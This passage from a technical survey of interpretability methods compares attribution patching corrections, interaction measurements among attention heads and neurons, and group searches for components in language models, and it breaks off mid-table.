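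The method was tested on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
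| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names, except on Pythia-410M, where a single step overshoots badly. It hardly helps for facts, so curvature may not be the main problem there. Integrated gradients, a slower method that averages the gradient at many points between the clean and patched activations, should converge to the exact effect. With ten points, it still left an error of 41% for facts on Gemma-2-2B and 64% on Pythia-410M. Either the score changes very abruptly between those points, or the estimates and the reference do not measure quite the same intervention.

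One head in GPT-2, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. The correction moves it to 12th, so a researcher who verifies heads in ranked order reaches it 15 queries sooner.

Zhang and Wang also compared their one-step correction with AtP* on the attention heads of Pythia-410M. AtP* reduced the error by 34%, and the one-step correction reduced it by 77%. This is not a fair test of the original AtP*, because its attention repair applies to key and query vectors, but the comparison used the heads' outputs. Zhang and Wang also had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing components whose activation region changes, which is not how the original works.

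One proposal for saving computation is to correct only the unreliable estimates. Its reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. But calculating the score requires the curvature term, which can then be added to the estimate directly. The score can therefore save computation only by showing which components need several steps.

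### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

In October 2026, the same two researchers and a colleague published GUIDED-AP, a correction that takes less compute (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). It relies on the observation that most of the errors in a layer tend to have the same sign on a given prompt. A small sample of exact measurements therefore shows roughly how far off the other estimates are.

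For each layer, the method makes 256 exact measurements:

1. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and patches eight neurons from each group, 64 in total.
2. It takes the median error of these 64 estimates and adds it to the estimate of every neuron it does not measure.
3. It spends the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates and uses their exact values.

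Compared with spending the same amount of time measuring only the components with the largest estimates, GUIDED-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons per layer, so 256 measurements cover 1% of them.

The sample has to be representative. Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on one task. The median also worked better than the mean in all nine settings, because a few neurons have very large errors. A sample of 32 worked about as well as one of 64.

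On Gemma-2-9B, they also timed several other methods for a layer of 14,336 neurons. These are the results for the task about names, with the sum of all errors as a percentage of the sum of all true effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Attribution patching, largest estimates measured exactly | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP*, largest estimates measured exactly | 1.29% | 3.5 |
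| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

Applying the curvature correction to one neuron took about eight times as long as measuring that neuron exactly, and the five-step version for 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of the whole layer. The correction may still make sense for a few hundred heads.

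The time GUIDED-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. On this task, measuring the largest estimates would take 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the error below 1%, nearly eight times as long as GUIDED-AP. For subject-verb agreement, 32 measurements are enough and take a third as long as GUIDED-AP. For facts, GUIDED-AP does not bring the error below 1%.

The gain is also of limited use for finding the most important neurons. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate does not change their order, unless they are sorted by absolute size and a negative estimate moves past a positive one. Both GUIDED-AP and the simpler alternative already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction is more useful for getting accurate values for the whole layer.

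A second version uses 1,600 exact measurements on a calibration set of earlier prompts to estimate each attention head's typical error. It then corrects the head's estimated average effect on new prompts without measuring anything on them. For facts, this reduced the error by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B. For names on Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because calibration measures heads on the prompts where their estimates are largest, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Where the correction helps, it must be used on an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much work as calibration took.

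### What a search for single effects leaves out

All three studies use the effect of patching one component alone as the ground truth. By this standard, an attribution patching estimate of zero for a dormant backup component is correct.

The cost measure would even penalise a group search for coming across a backup pair. If both members are in the same block, patching the block breaks the behaviour, so the search splits the block and tests each member alone. Each has an effect of zero, and the cost measure counts all these queries as wasted. A method designed to find interactions would instead stop at this block and look for the combination responsible.

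The settings are also unsuitable for finding pairs. Two given neurons out of 2.3 million end up in the same block of 250 about once in 9,200 random divisions. Random subsets of 1% or 3% also rarely include both, and larger subsets gave worse estimates of single effects.

An exact list of single effects omits the interactions between attention heads, which matter as soon as several heads change together. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest how large this omission is. For each attention head in Qwen3-8B, they compared the curvature of the head's own effect with its second-order interactions with the other 1,151 heads. For the median head, the combined interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares) were 77 times as large as the head's own curvature.

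AtP* therefore shows which of the tested methods finds large single effects with the least compute, but not whether group searches or gradients are better at finding interactions. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues search directly for the subset of heads and neurons that jointly matter most for a chosen score. They use soft interventions to avoid testing every combination.

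## Experiments that measure interactions directly

The methods for finding groups assume that effects roughly add up, that strong interactions are few and involve few components, or that ablating more components never restores a behaviour. Researchers can test these assumptions by measuring combinations of components directly, at least in a small model or among a few chosen components. The results depend on the kind of component and, to a surprising degree, on the choice of prompts.

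### A circuit for completing a name

The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", taken before the model converts scores to probabilities. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this kind, and the model scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of them.

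"Interpretability in the Wild" traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. Together these heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2 | pass information about the first "John" to the word after it |
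| Induction | 4 | use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating all three name movers together and then looking again for heads that affect the output directly. A sweep of single ablations would not have revealed the backup heads. The experiment took few measurements because the researchers already knew which heads did the same job and were worth ablating together.

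The ablations used prompts with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no repetition to detect and no right answer.

### Splitting a patching effect in two

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a component in the clean run differs from the effect of restoring it in the corrupted run by exactly an interaction term.

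The proof compares four runs. Write Y(r, m) for the score when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and component M has its activation from prompt m, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then:

- ablation effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)
- pure effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Adding the last two lines gives the first, so the ablation effect equals the pure effect plus the interaction. The pure effect is the effect of restoring M when M alone carries information from the clean prompt. The interaction is how much M's effect changes when the rest of the model also has that information.

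For a member of a backup pair, the ablation effect is 0, the pure effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. For a member of a jointly necessary pair, the ablation effect is 1, the pure effect is 0 and the interaction is +1. These signs are for retained components and are reversed for ablated ones.

If the score is smooth, the interaction equals

δᴍᵀ H δʀ,

where δᴍ is the change in M's output between the two prompts, δʀ is the change in the information that bypasses M on its way to later layers, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the states between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if either part stays the same or if the later computation is linear. It tends to be small when the two prompts are similar.

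The effect of ablating a single component is the sum of its pure effect and its interaction with the rest of the model. Ablating a set of components adds the interactions among its members. The effect of ablating 26 heads is thus the sum of 26 pure effects, 26 interactions with the rest of the model, and about 67 million interactions within the set. Measuring every head in both directions gives only the first 52 terms.

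### How the prompts change the ranking

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by ablation effect and again by pure effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
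| Indirect object | the names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

(In the greater-than task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.)

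The two indirect-object results for GPT-2 small involve the same model and behaviour, so the difference between 0.919 and 0.509 comes from the corrupted prompts. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, as the original does. The heads that detect repetition therefore behave similarly on both prompts, and patching them changes little. Ranking by single ablations then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. The interactions are small because the experiment barely tests this part of the circuit, so they don't show that swapping the names gives a better experiment.

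Artificial test models can mislead for a similar reason. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component on any input pair. A method that ignores interactions could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### Heads that one direction misses

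When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, the two rankings miss different important heads. The table shows average effects on the logit difference for seven of the 26 heads, with ranks among all 144 in brackets. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Group | Ablation effect | Pure effect | Interaction with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
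| 9.6 | name mover | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.11 (20) | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | −0.02 (128) | 0.08 (12) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) | +1.06 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | +0.37 |

Ablating one head at a time underestimates the effects of both the name movers and their backups. Ablating head 9.6 even improves the score, although restoring it in a corrupted run has the second-largest effect of any head. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, and these four rank 4th to 12th by pure effect but 15th to 128th by ablation effect.

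Restoration misses most of the heads that only prepare information for other heads. The nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads are all in the top 26 by ablation effect, but only one of them, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by pure effect. This is because a signal that a name is repeated has little effect in a run where the later heads cannot act on it.

A head's negative interaction with the rest of the model does not show which components it backs up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers together and measured the backup heads again. For three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers, the ablation effect changed by at most 0.02. The effect of head 10.2, whose interaction with the rest of the model is only −0.07, grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 lowered the score by 0.36 before the name movers were ablated and raised it by 0.24 afterwards. Some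 labelled backups may have hardly responded because Wang and colleagues selected them by their direct effect on the output, whereas these are total effects, which include any response by later heads.

### Interactions between pairs of heads

The S-inhibition heads rely on the heads that detect the repeated name, so ablating either kind should make the other less important. As expected, all 36 pairs between these groups have negative interactions. The strongest is −0.50, between heads 8.6 and 5.5.

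All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive interactions, up to +0.63. For ablation effects, a positive sign usually suggests backup, but these heads do different jobs, so the sign alone does not identify the mechanism, as with negative interactions. The negative name mover 10.7 lowers the score by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 after head 8.6 is ablated. Removing 10.7 therefore recovers less of the score when 8.6 is already ablated, and ablating both heads leaves the score lower than the single effects predict.

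All 44 of these interactions differ reliably from zero, and 19 exceed 0.1 in size, so interactions inside this circuit are not strictly sparse. But these pairs belong to groups that researchers already expected to interact, and they are a small fraction of the model's 10,296 pairs of heads.

Aghilar and colleagues measured synergy and redundancy separately for 45 pairs of heads on the same task. Synergy was strongest between induction and S-inhibition heads (0.383, with a redundancy of 0.003), which agrees with the negative ablation interactions for those groups. Redundancy was strongest between duplicate-token and induction heads (0.226, with no synergy), which makes sense because both detect the repeated name, though by different routes.

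Partial backup also occurs between whole blocks of neurons. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the block in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. The combined drop exceeded the sum both when they replaced the activations with an average and when they took the replacements from a single prompt.

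### When ablating more does less damage

On the prompts with names, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The score is therefore not monotone. Ablating all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. Without the circuit, these heads seem to push the model towards the wrong name. If the intact score is about 3.56, as in the larger sample of Wang and colleagues, ablating only the circuit leaves a preference of about 1.2 for the wrong name, while ablating every head leaves almost no preference.

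Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had observed something similar when removing connections between components instead of whole heads. They also tested whether published circuits match the full model, contain all the information relevant to the task, and have no unnecessary connections. The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, so it is an imperfect standard for judging a search.

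A score that is not monotone can still give a monotone yes-or-no behaviour. For example, if the behaviour counts as intact whenever the model prefers the right name, ablating the circuit breaks it on average, and ablating all the heads does not restore it. A stricter threshold can violate monotonicity with just two heads. If the behaviour fails when the logit difference drops by more than 1, ablating head 8.6 breaks it, with a drop of 1.21. Ablating head 10.7 as well reduces the drop to 1.21 − 1.25 + 0.63, or about 0.6, which restores the behaviour. A group test that ablates both heads would therefore rule out head 8.6, even though it has the largest single effect of any head in the model.

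### Larger groups of heads

Several studies have ablated larger groups, but usually without measuring enough subsets to identify the mechanism. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. It reports that ablating six important heads together does only 0.17 to 0.24 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects, and concludes that the heads compensate for each other. But, as with the heads of the particle-jet classifier, joint necessity would also explain the shortfall. If the behavior required all six heads, ablating any one would do as much damage as ablating all of them, and the ratio would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

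*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the effects of ablating five induction heads, the rest of the larger community they belong to, and the whole community. In the four models where the five heads matter on their own, the effects of ablating the two parts separately add up to much more than the effect of ablating the whole community. The paper describes this as heavy overlap, but the result is ambiguous in the same way. The comparison also lacks a separate control group in Pythia-2.8B, because the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads and too few others remain in the same layers.

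### Every subset of twelve neurons

Twelve components have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to measure them all. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for groups of neurons in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The interpretability company Goodfire inspired this work by showing that removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

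The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then to Scar. Yavuz patched in activations from a prompt that asks only for the main character. The score is the margin, which is the logit of the right answer (here, Scar) minus the logit of the intermediate answer (Simba). The answer flips when the margin falls below zero. For each question, the 12 neurons were the six with the largest measured effects and the next six ranked by gradient estimate.

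| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions where patching all 12 neurons flips the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Variance explained by adding single effects (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Typical effect relative to the sum of single effects | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs with a strong interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Median size of the smallest flipping subset | 4 | 2 | 2 |
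| Questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The R² test is demanding because the additive prediction uses the measured single effects and fits only one overall scaling factor. A backup pair would add nothing to this prediction because its single effects are zero.

Weak interactions may be common even though strong ones are rare. An interaction counted as strong if it exceeded both 5% of the full group's effect and three times the numerical noise. That noise reached 0.5 logits in one model, so an interaction of more than 1 logit could go uncounted there. The effects of subsets were also about 20% smaller than the sum of their members' effects. If the full group falls short by that much and only pairs are responsible, the average interaction among the 66 pairs is 0.3% of the sum. Pairs would then be close to additive on average, and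 a search for a few large interactions would not explain the shortfall.

An earlier experiment shows that neurons can have additive effects without carrying information specific to each question. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%. Their effects added up almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and no pair interacted strongly. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so the model depended on a constant signal from them, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

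The choice of neurons also favours a finding of additivity, because both rules select neurons that matter individually. Yavuz acknowledges that they may miss neurons that matter only in combination. The patching affected only the last position of the prompt.

### How additive effects produce several sufficient groups

In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group flipped the answer, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it. This can happen when effects simply add up, so it doesn't imply a complicated mechanism.

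Suppose 12 neurons each lower the margin by 1, independently. If the margin is 4.5, any five neurons flip the answer, so many pairs of flipping groups are disjoint. If the margin is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap. When effects are additive and no neuron works in the opposite direction, disjoint flipping groups can exist only if the total effect is more than twice the margin.

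The measurements fit this explanation fairly well. Disjoint flipping groups existed in 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results. Additivity cannot explain every case, however. In Llama-3.2-1B, the median effect of the full group was 1.89 times the margin, yet 7 of the 11 questions had disjoint groups. In at least two of those 7, either the groups' effects overlapped or some of the other neurons worked in the opposite direction.

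Effects in the capital-cities experiment were almost perfectly additive, yet a threshold at half the full effect still produced between 15 and 306 smallest groups per question. A hypergraph search would have to list all of them. Each group is a blocking set under hitting-set duality, so finding one does not show that its members form a special unit.

Yavuz also had to correct the test for a smallest group. The original version removed one neuron at a time and checked whether the rest still had the required effect. Because effects need not be monotone, the final version checks every smaller subset, which is feasible for 12 neurons but not for a thousand heads.

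### How learned features combine

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks rewrite a model's activation as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of these features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features in one layer and removed a different random half of them in each of 384 measurements, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They fitted additive and pairwise models to 256 of the measurements and tested the predictions on the other 128.

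The main tests covered six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the layers chosen for these tests, the additive model left a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained. Adding pair terms typically recovered between 60% and 90% of that variance, but only 28% for the greater-than task in Gemma-3 4B. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random triple terms gave worse predictions in all 18 settings. This supports the low-order assumption, at least for features in a single layer.

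Backup pairs can exist even when an additive model leaves little variance unexplained. When half of the components are removed at random, the best additive fit explains two-thirds of the variance even for a perfect backup pair. If 14 of 16 features each contributed 1 independently and the other two formed a backup pair worth 1, the additive model would leave only 1.7% of the variance unexplained. Removing either member of the pair alone would have no effect, so finding the pair would require a model with pair terms.

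Fitting pair terms takes more measurements. The pairwise model has 137 coefficients, and with 160 measurements it ranked new combinations better than the additive model in only 9 of the 18 settings. With 224 measurements it did so in all 18.

Additivity also depended on the choice of features and layer. Ma and colleagues mixed the same 16 contributions into 16 new directions with the same total, and the additive fit was worse for these directions in every setting. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share rose from 2.2% to 12.0%. Across three behaviours in the same models, the additive fit left 11% to 28% unexplained in the earliest layer tested, and this share fell towards the later layers in eight of nine comparisons. The fall is plausible because features in later layers pass through fewer nonlinear steps before the output.

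The additive model did much worse in an experiment with steering, which means adding features to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took one feature from each of 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions for 1,024 combinations of these features. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. In 5 of the 14 subjects, the pairwise model predicted worse than the additive one. It is unclear how much of the additive model's worse performance here comes from the features themselves, because features in different layers can affect each other on the way to the output and accuracy changes in jumps.

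### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues compare ablation with restoration to distinguish AND gates, whose inputs are jointly necessary, from OR gates, whose inputs back each other up. They also count how often each kind occurs among the connections between components. They call a component an ADDER gate if each of its inputs makes its own contribution.

They ran each search in both directions on GPT-2 small, with about the same number of connections in both results. To check the labels, they then removed one or both of two connections to the same component. The table gives the remaining contribution to the output for one example of each gate. This contribution is measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

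| Connections intact | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| one | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 or 0.36 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the indirect-object circuit, AND gates mostly combine heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needs both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

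The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER connections depend heavily on the search method. For circuits of about 1,000 connections on this task, a greedy search found between 259 and 429 connections of each type. A method that learns which connections to keep found 605 ADDER connections. This method favours connections with large individual contributions, whereas the members of an AND or OR gate share their contribution. These counts therefore do not show what fraction of GPT-2's connections is additive.

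Searching in both directions found connections that ablation missed. Chen and colleagues removed a circuit of 5,000 connections and measured how accurately the rest of the model did the task. Accuracy was 29% when they chose the circuit using gradient estimates for ablation alone, and 9% when they used estimates for both directions.

The classification mislabels some ADDER connections if one direction returns more connections than the other. Returning equal numbers reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The classification also has no category for other relationships, such as an XOR gate, where exactly one of two inputs must be active. S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative name mover 10.7 do not fit the three types either, because one head changes how much harm the other does.

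### Where the assumptions held

Additivity held best for neurons that researchers had selected for their individual effects and for features within one late layer. In both cases, most of the model stayed intact. Additivity failed for the attention heads of the indirect-object circuit, which depend on each other across layers, and for steering in many layers at once. An additive search is therefore a reasonable first step for neurons in one layer, but a poor way to describe how heads in different layers work together.

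There is good evidence that interactions within a single layer are low-order, because pairs explained most of what single effects did not. There is little such evidence for heads across a whole model, because these studies measured only selected pairs and a few large groups. Whether interactions are sparse depends on how strong they must be to count. Few pairs of neurons interacted strongly, but many may have interacted weakly, and all 44 tested pairs of circuit heads interacted. Monotonicity has the weakest support, because even a single ablation can improve the score.

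A corrupted prompt that differs little from the clean one makes effects look more additive, but it may miss parts of the mechanism and interactions that a more different prompt would expose. Before relying on an additive search, a researcher could compare the effects of ablating and restoring each of a few hundred components, using more than one kind of corrupted prompt. This takes two queries per component for each kind of prompt. Large disagreements would reveal interactions, but close agreement would not rule them out, because ablation and restoration can both miss a component in a circuit that needs one member from each of two backup pairs.

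## Searches in large language models

Researchers don't know in advance which components a search of a large model should return. They therefore check the result by ablating the returned components and testing whether the behaviour fails while other abilities remain intact. Passing this test shows that these components matter to the behaviour, but not that the search found all the components that do.

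### Five heads per capability

Bair and colleagues tested compressed sensing on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 attention heads. They looked for the heads behind mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. They tested mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In each query, they zeroed a few per cent of the heads and measured accuracy on 100 problems. They then fitted an additive model with the Lasso, ablated the five heads with the largest estimated effects, and measured how much accuracy fell on the full set of problems.

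They compared this with two searches that test heads one at a time. A single sweep ablates each head once and selects the five with the largest effects. A repeated sweep selects only the head with the largest effect, leaves it ablated, and repeats the test on the remaining heads until it has selected five. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B's score dropped after the five selected heads were ablated.

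| Capability | Repeated sweep, 5,120 queries | Single sweep, 1,024 queries | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 with 100 queries |
| Programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 with 200 queries |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 with 200 queries |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 with 100 queries |

Ablating the five mathematics heads lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by only 1.1 points, and ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points. The design of the queries also mattered. These results come from a balanced design, which ablates every head about equally often. When each query chose its heads independently at random, the drop on GSM8K was 39.5 points, even with 200 queries.

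The 48.4-point drop came from a better run than average. Over three random seeds, the average drop was 40.6 points with 100 queries, with a standard deviation of 6.8, and 52.4 points with 300 queries. In the other models, the average drop on GSM8K ranged from 22.8 points in Llama-3.2-1B to 60.5 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Some searches varied much more between runs. For swearing in Qwen-2.5-14B, the average drop was 32.6 points with a standard deviation of 30.2, so at least one run probably found little.

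Some abilities do not depend on just a few heads. On three sets of questions about hazardous knowledge, ablating five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 0.5 to 3.2 points, and none of the search methods found a large effect.

The two sweeps also provide evidence of interactions. If effects were additive and measurements exact, both sweeps would select the same five heads. But the repeated sweep did more damage on all four tasks, including 27.6 points more on swearing. Both sweeps selected head 11.2 first for that task, and ablating this head alone seems to remove about 82% of the swear words. Ablating it together with the other four heads from the single sweep removed only 60%, so those four ablations apparently restored some of the swearing. The score comes from 12 prompts and may be noisy, but this is another sign that behaviours in real models are not always monotone.

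### Agreement with single ablation

On mathematics, the search does about as much damage as the single sweep, but often with different heads. The five heads it found included, on average, a third of the single sweep's top five with 100 queries and 53% with 300 queries.

Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, matter much. Ablating both lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. Earlier research had found that in arithmetic, 16.21 attends to the first number and 15.13 to the second. The remaining heads have small effects, so two methods can easily rank them differently.

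This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The top two heads should be the easiest to find, yet agreement on them was only 50% with 100 queries and 67% with 300. In the run that gave the 48.4-point drop, the search ranked head 15.13 first but head 16.21 only fourth. One reason may be that 100 queries at a density of 2% ablate each head only about twice. The single sweep is also an imperfect standard, because an accuracy measured on 100 problems has a standard error of about 4 points.

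A head low on the list can still be important. As Bair and colleagues increased the number of ablated heads from one to five, the total drop grew from 28.1 points to 30.7, 33.8, 39.6 and 48.4. The fifth head added 8.8 points, more than the second and third together.

The figure of 100 queries also seems to exclude those used for tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 queries at densities of 1%, 2% and 5%, then keeping the setting whose heads do the most damage. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 queries, more than the 1,024 of the single sweep. The method therefore saves queries only if a researcher can reuse the settings, and the best settings varied between tasks and models.

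### ProxySPEX on three layers at a time

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, which extracts interactions from boosted trees, to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions about American history. They searched three layers at a time, at the beginning, middle and end of the model, and left the other layers intact, so each search covered 96 heads. For each query, they zeroed a random half of these heads, scaled up the output of the rest to compensate, and measured accuracy on 120 questions. Each search used 5,000 queries at 1.7 seconds each, which took about two and a half hours.

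Searching one block of layers at a time avoids much of the conflict between coverage and damage. Each query ablates about 48 heads, less than 5% of the model, but a quarter of the queries ablate any given pair of heads in the block. If the ablated 5% were spread over the whole model, only one query in 400 would ablate a given pair. However, the search cannot detect interactions between heads in different blocks, and covering the whole model would take 11 searches, or 55,000 queries and about 26 hours.

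Testing every head and all 4,560 pairs in the block directly would take 4,656 queries, which is fewer than the 5,000 random queries. The random queries are more useful for larger groups, such as the 142,880 triples, and for measuring how heads behave when many others are missing.

Butler and colleagues used the results for pruning, which means removing as many heads as possible while keeping accuracy high. They fitted ProxySPEX's trees and an additive Lasso model to the same 5,000 scores and used each fit to choose which heads to keep. On 111 new questions, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with Lasso in all three blocks and at every level of pruning tested. The ProxySPEX choices also beat the best of 5,000 random choices of the same size. Because both fits used the same measurements, the improvement over Lasso probably comes from modelling interactions.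 The evidence is limited to one model and one school subject, and with 111 questions the standard error of each accuracy can be almost 5 percentage points.

Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The scaling may have created some of these interactions, since ablating one head changes the output of every other head in its layer. But the same scaling applied in all three blocks, so it does not obviously explain the increase.

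### An uneven comparison

Bair and colleagues compared the two methods by ablating the top five mathematics heads from each:

| Method | Heads searched | Queries | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

They conclude that leaving out interactions makes their search substantially more efficient, but the two methods were tested under conditions too different to support this. They lacked computing power, so they gave ProxySPEX only 500 queries, a tenth of its original budget. However, they restricted it to layers 14 to 16, which contain both of the dominant heads. This gave ProxySPEX about five queries per head, compared with 0.3 for compressed sensing, which also had to find the right layers.

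A fair test would fit an additive model to the same 500 measurements of the same 96 heads. Repeated runs would also help, because differences of a few points between single runs mean little. The drop of 41.1 points with 300 queries, for example, is 11 points below the average that Bair and colleagues report elsewhere for the same budget.

### Heads to remove and heads to keep

Bair and colleagues look for a few heads whose removal breaks a behaviour, whereas pruning is used to find a set of heads that preserves the behaviour when the others are removed. An additive model can be good enough for the first task and fail at the second.

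Suppose heads A and B back each other up, so the model loses 0.5 of its score only when both are ablated. Heads C and D independently add 0.2 and 0.1. An additive fit to queries that ablate half of the heads assigns 0.25 each to A and B, 0.2 to C and 0.1 to D. Single ablations assign zero to A and B. The table shows what happens if a researcher uses each result to choose two heads to remove or two to keep.

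| Basis for the choice | Two heads to remove | Drop in score | Two heads to keep | Remaining score |
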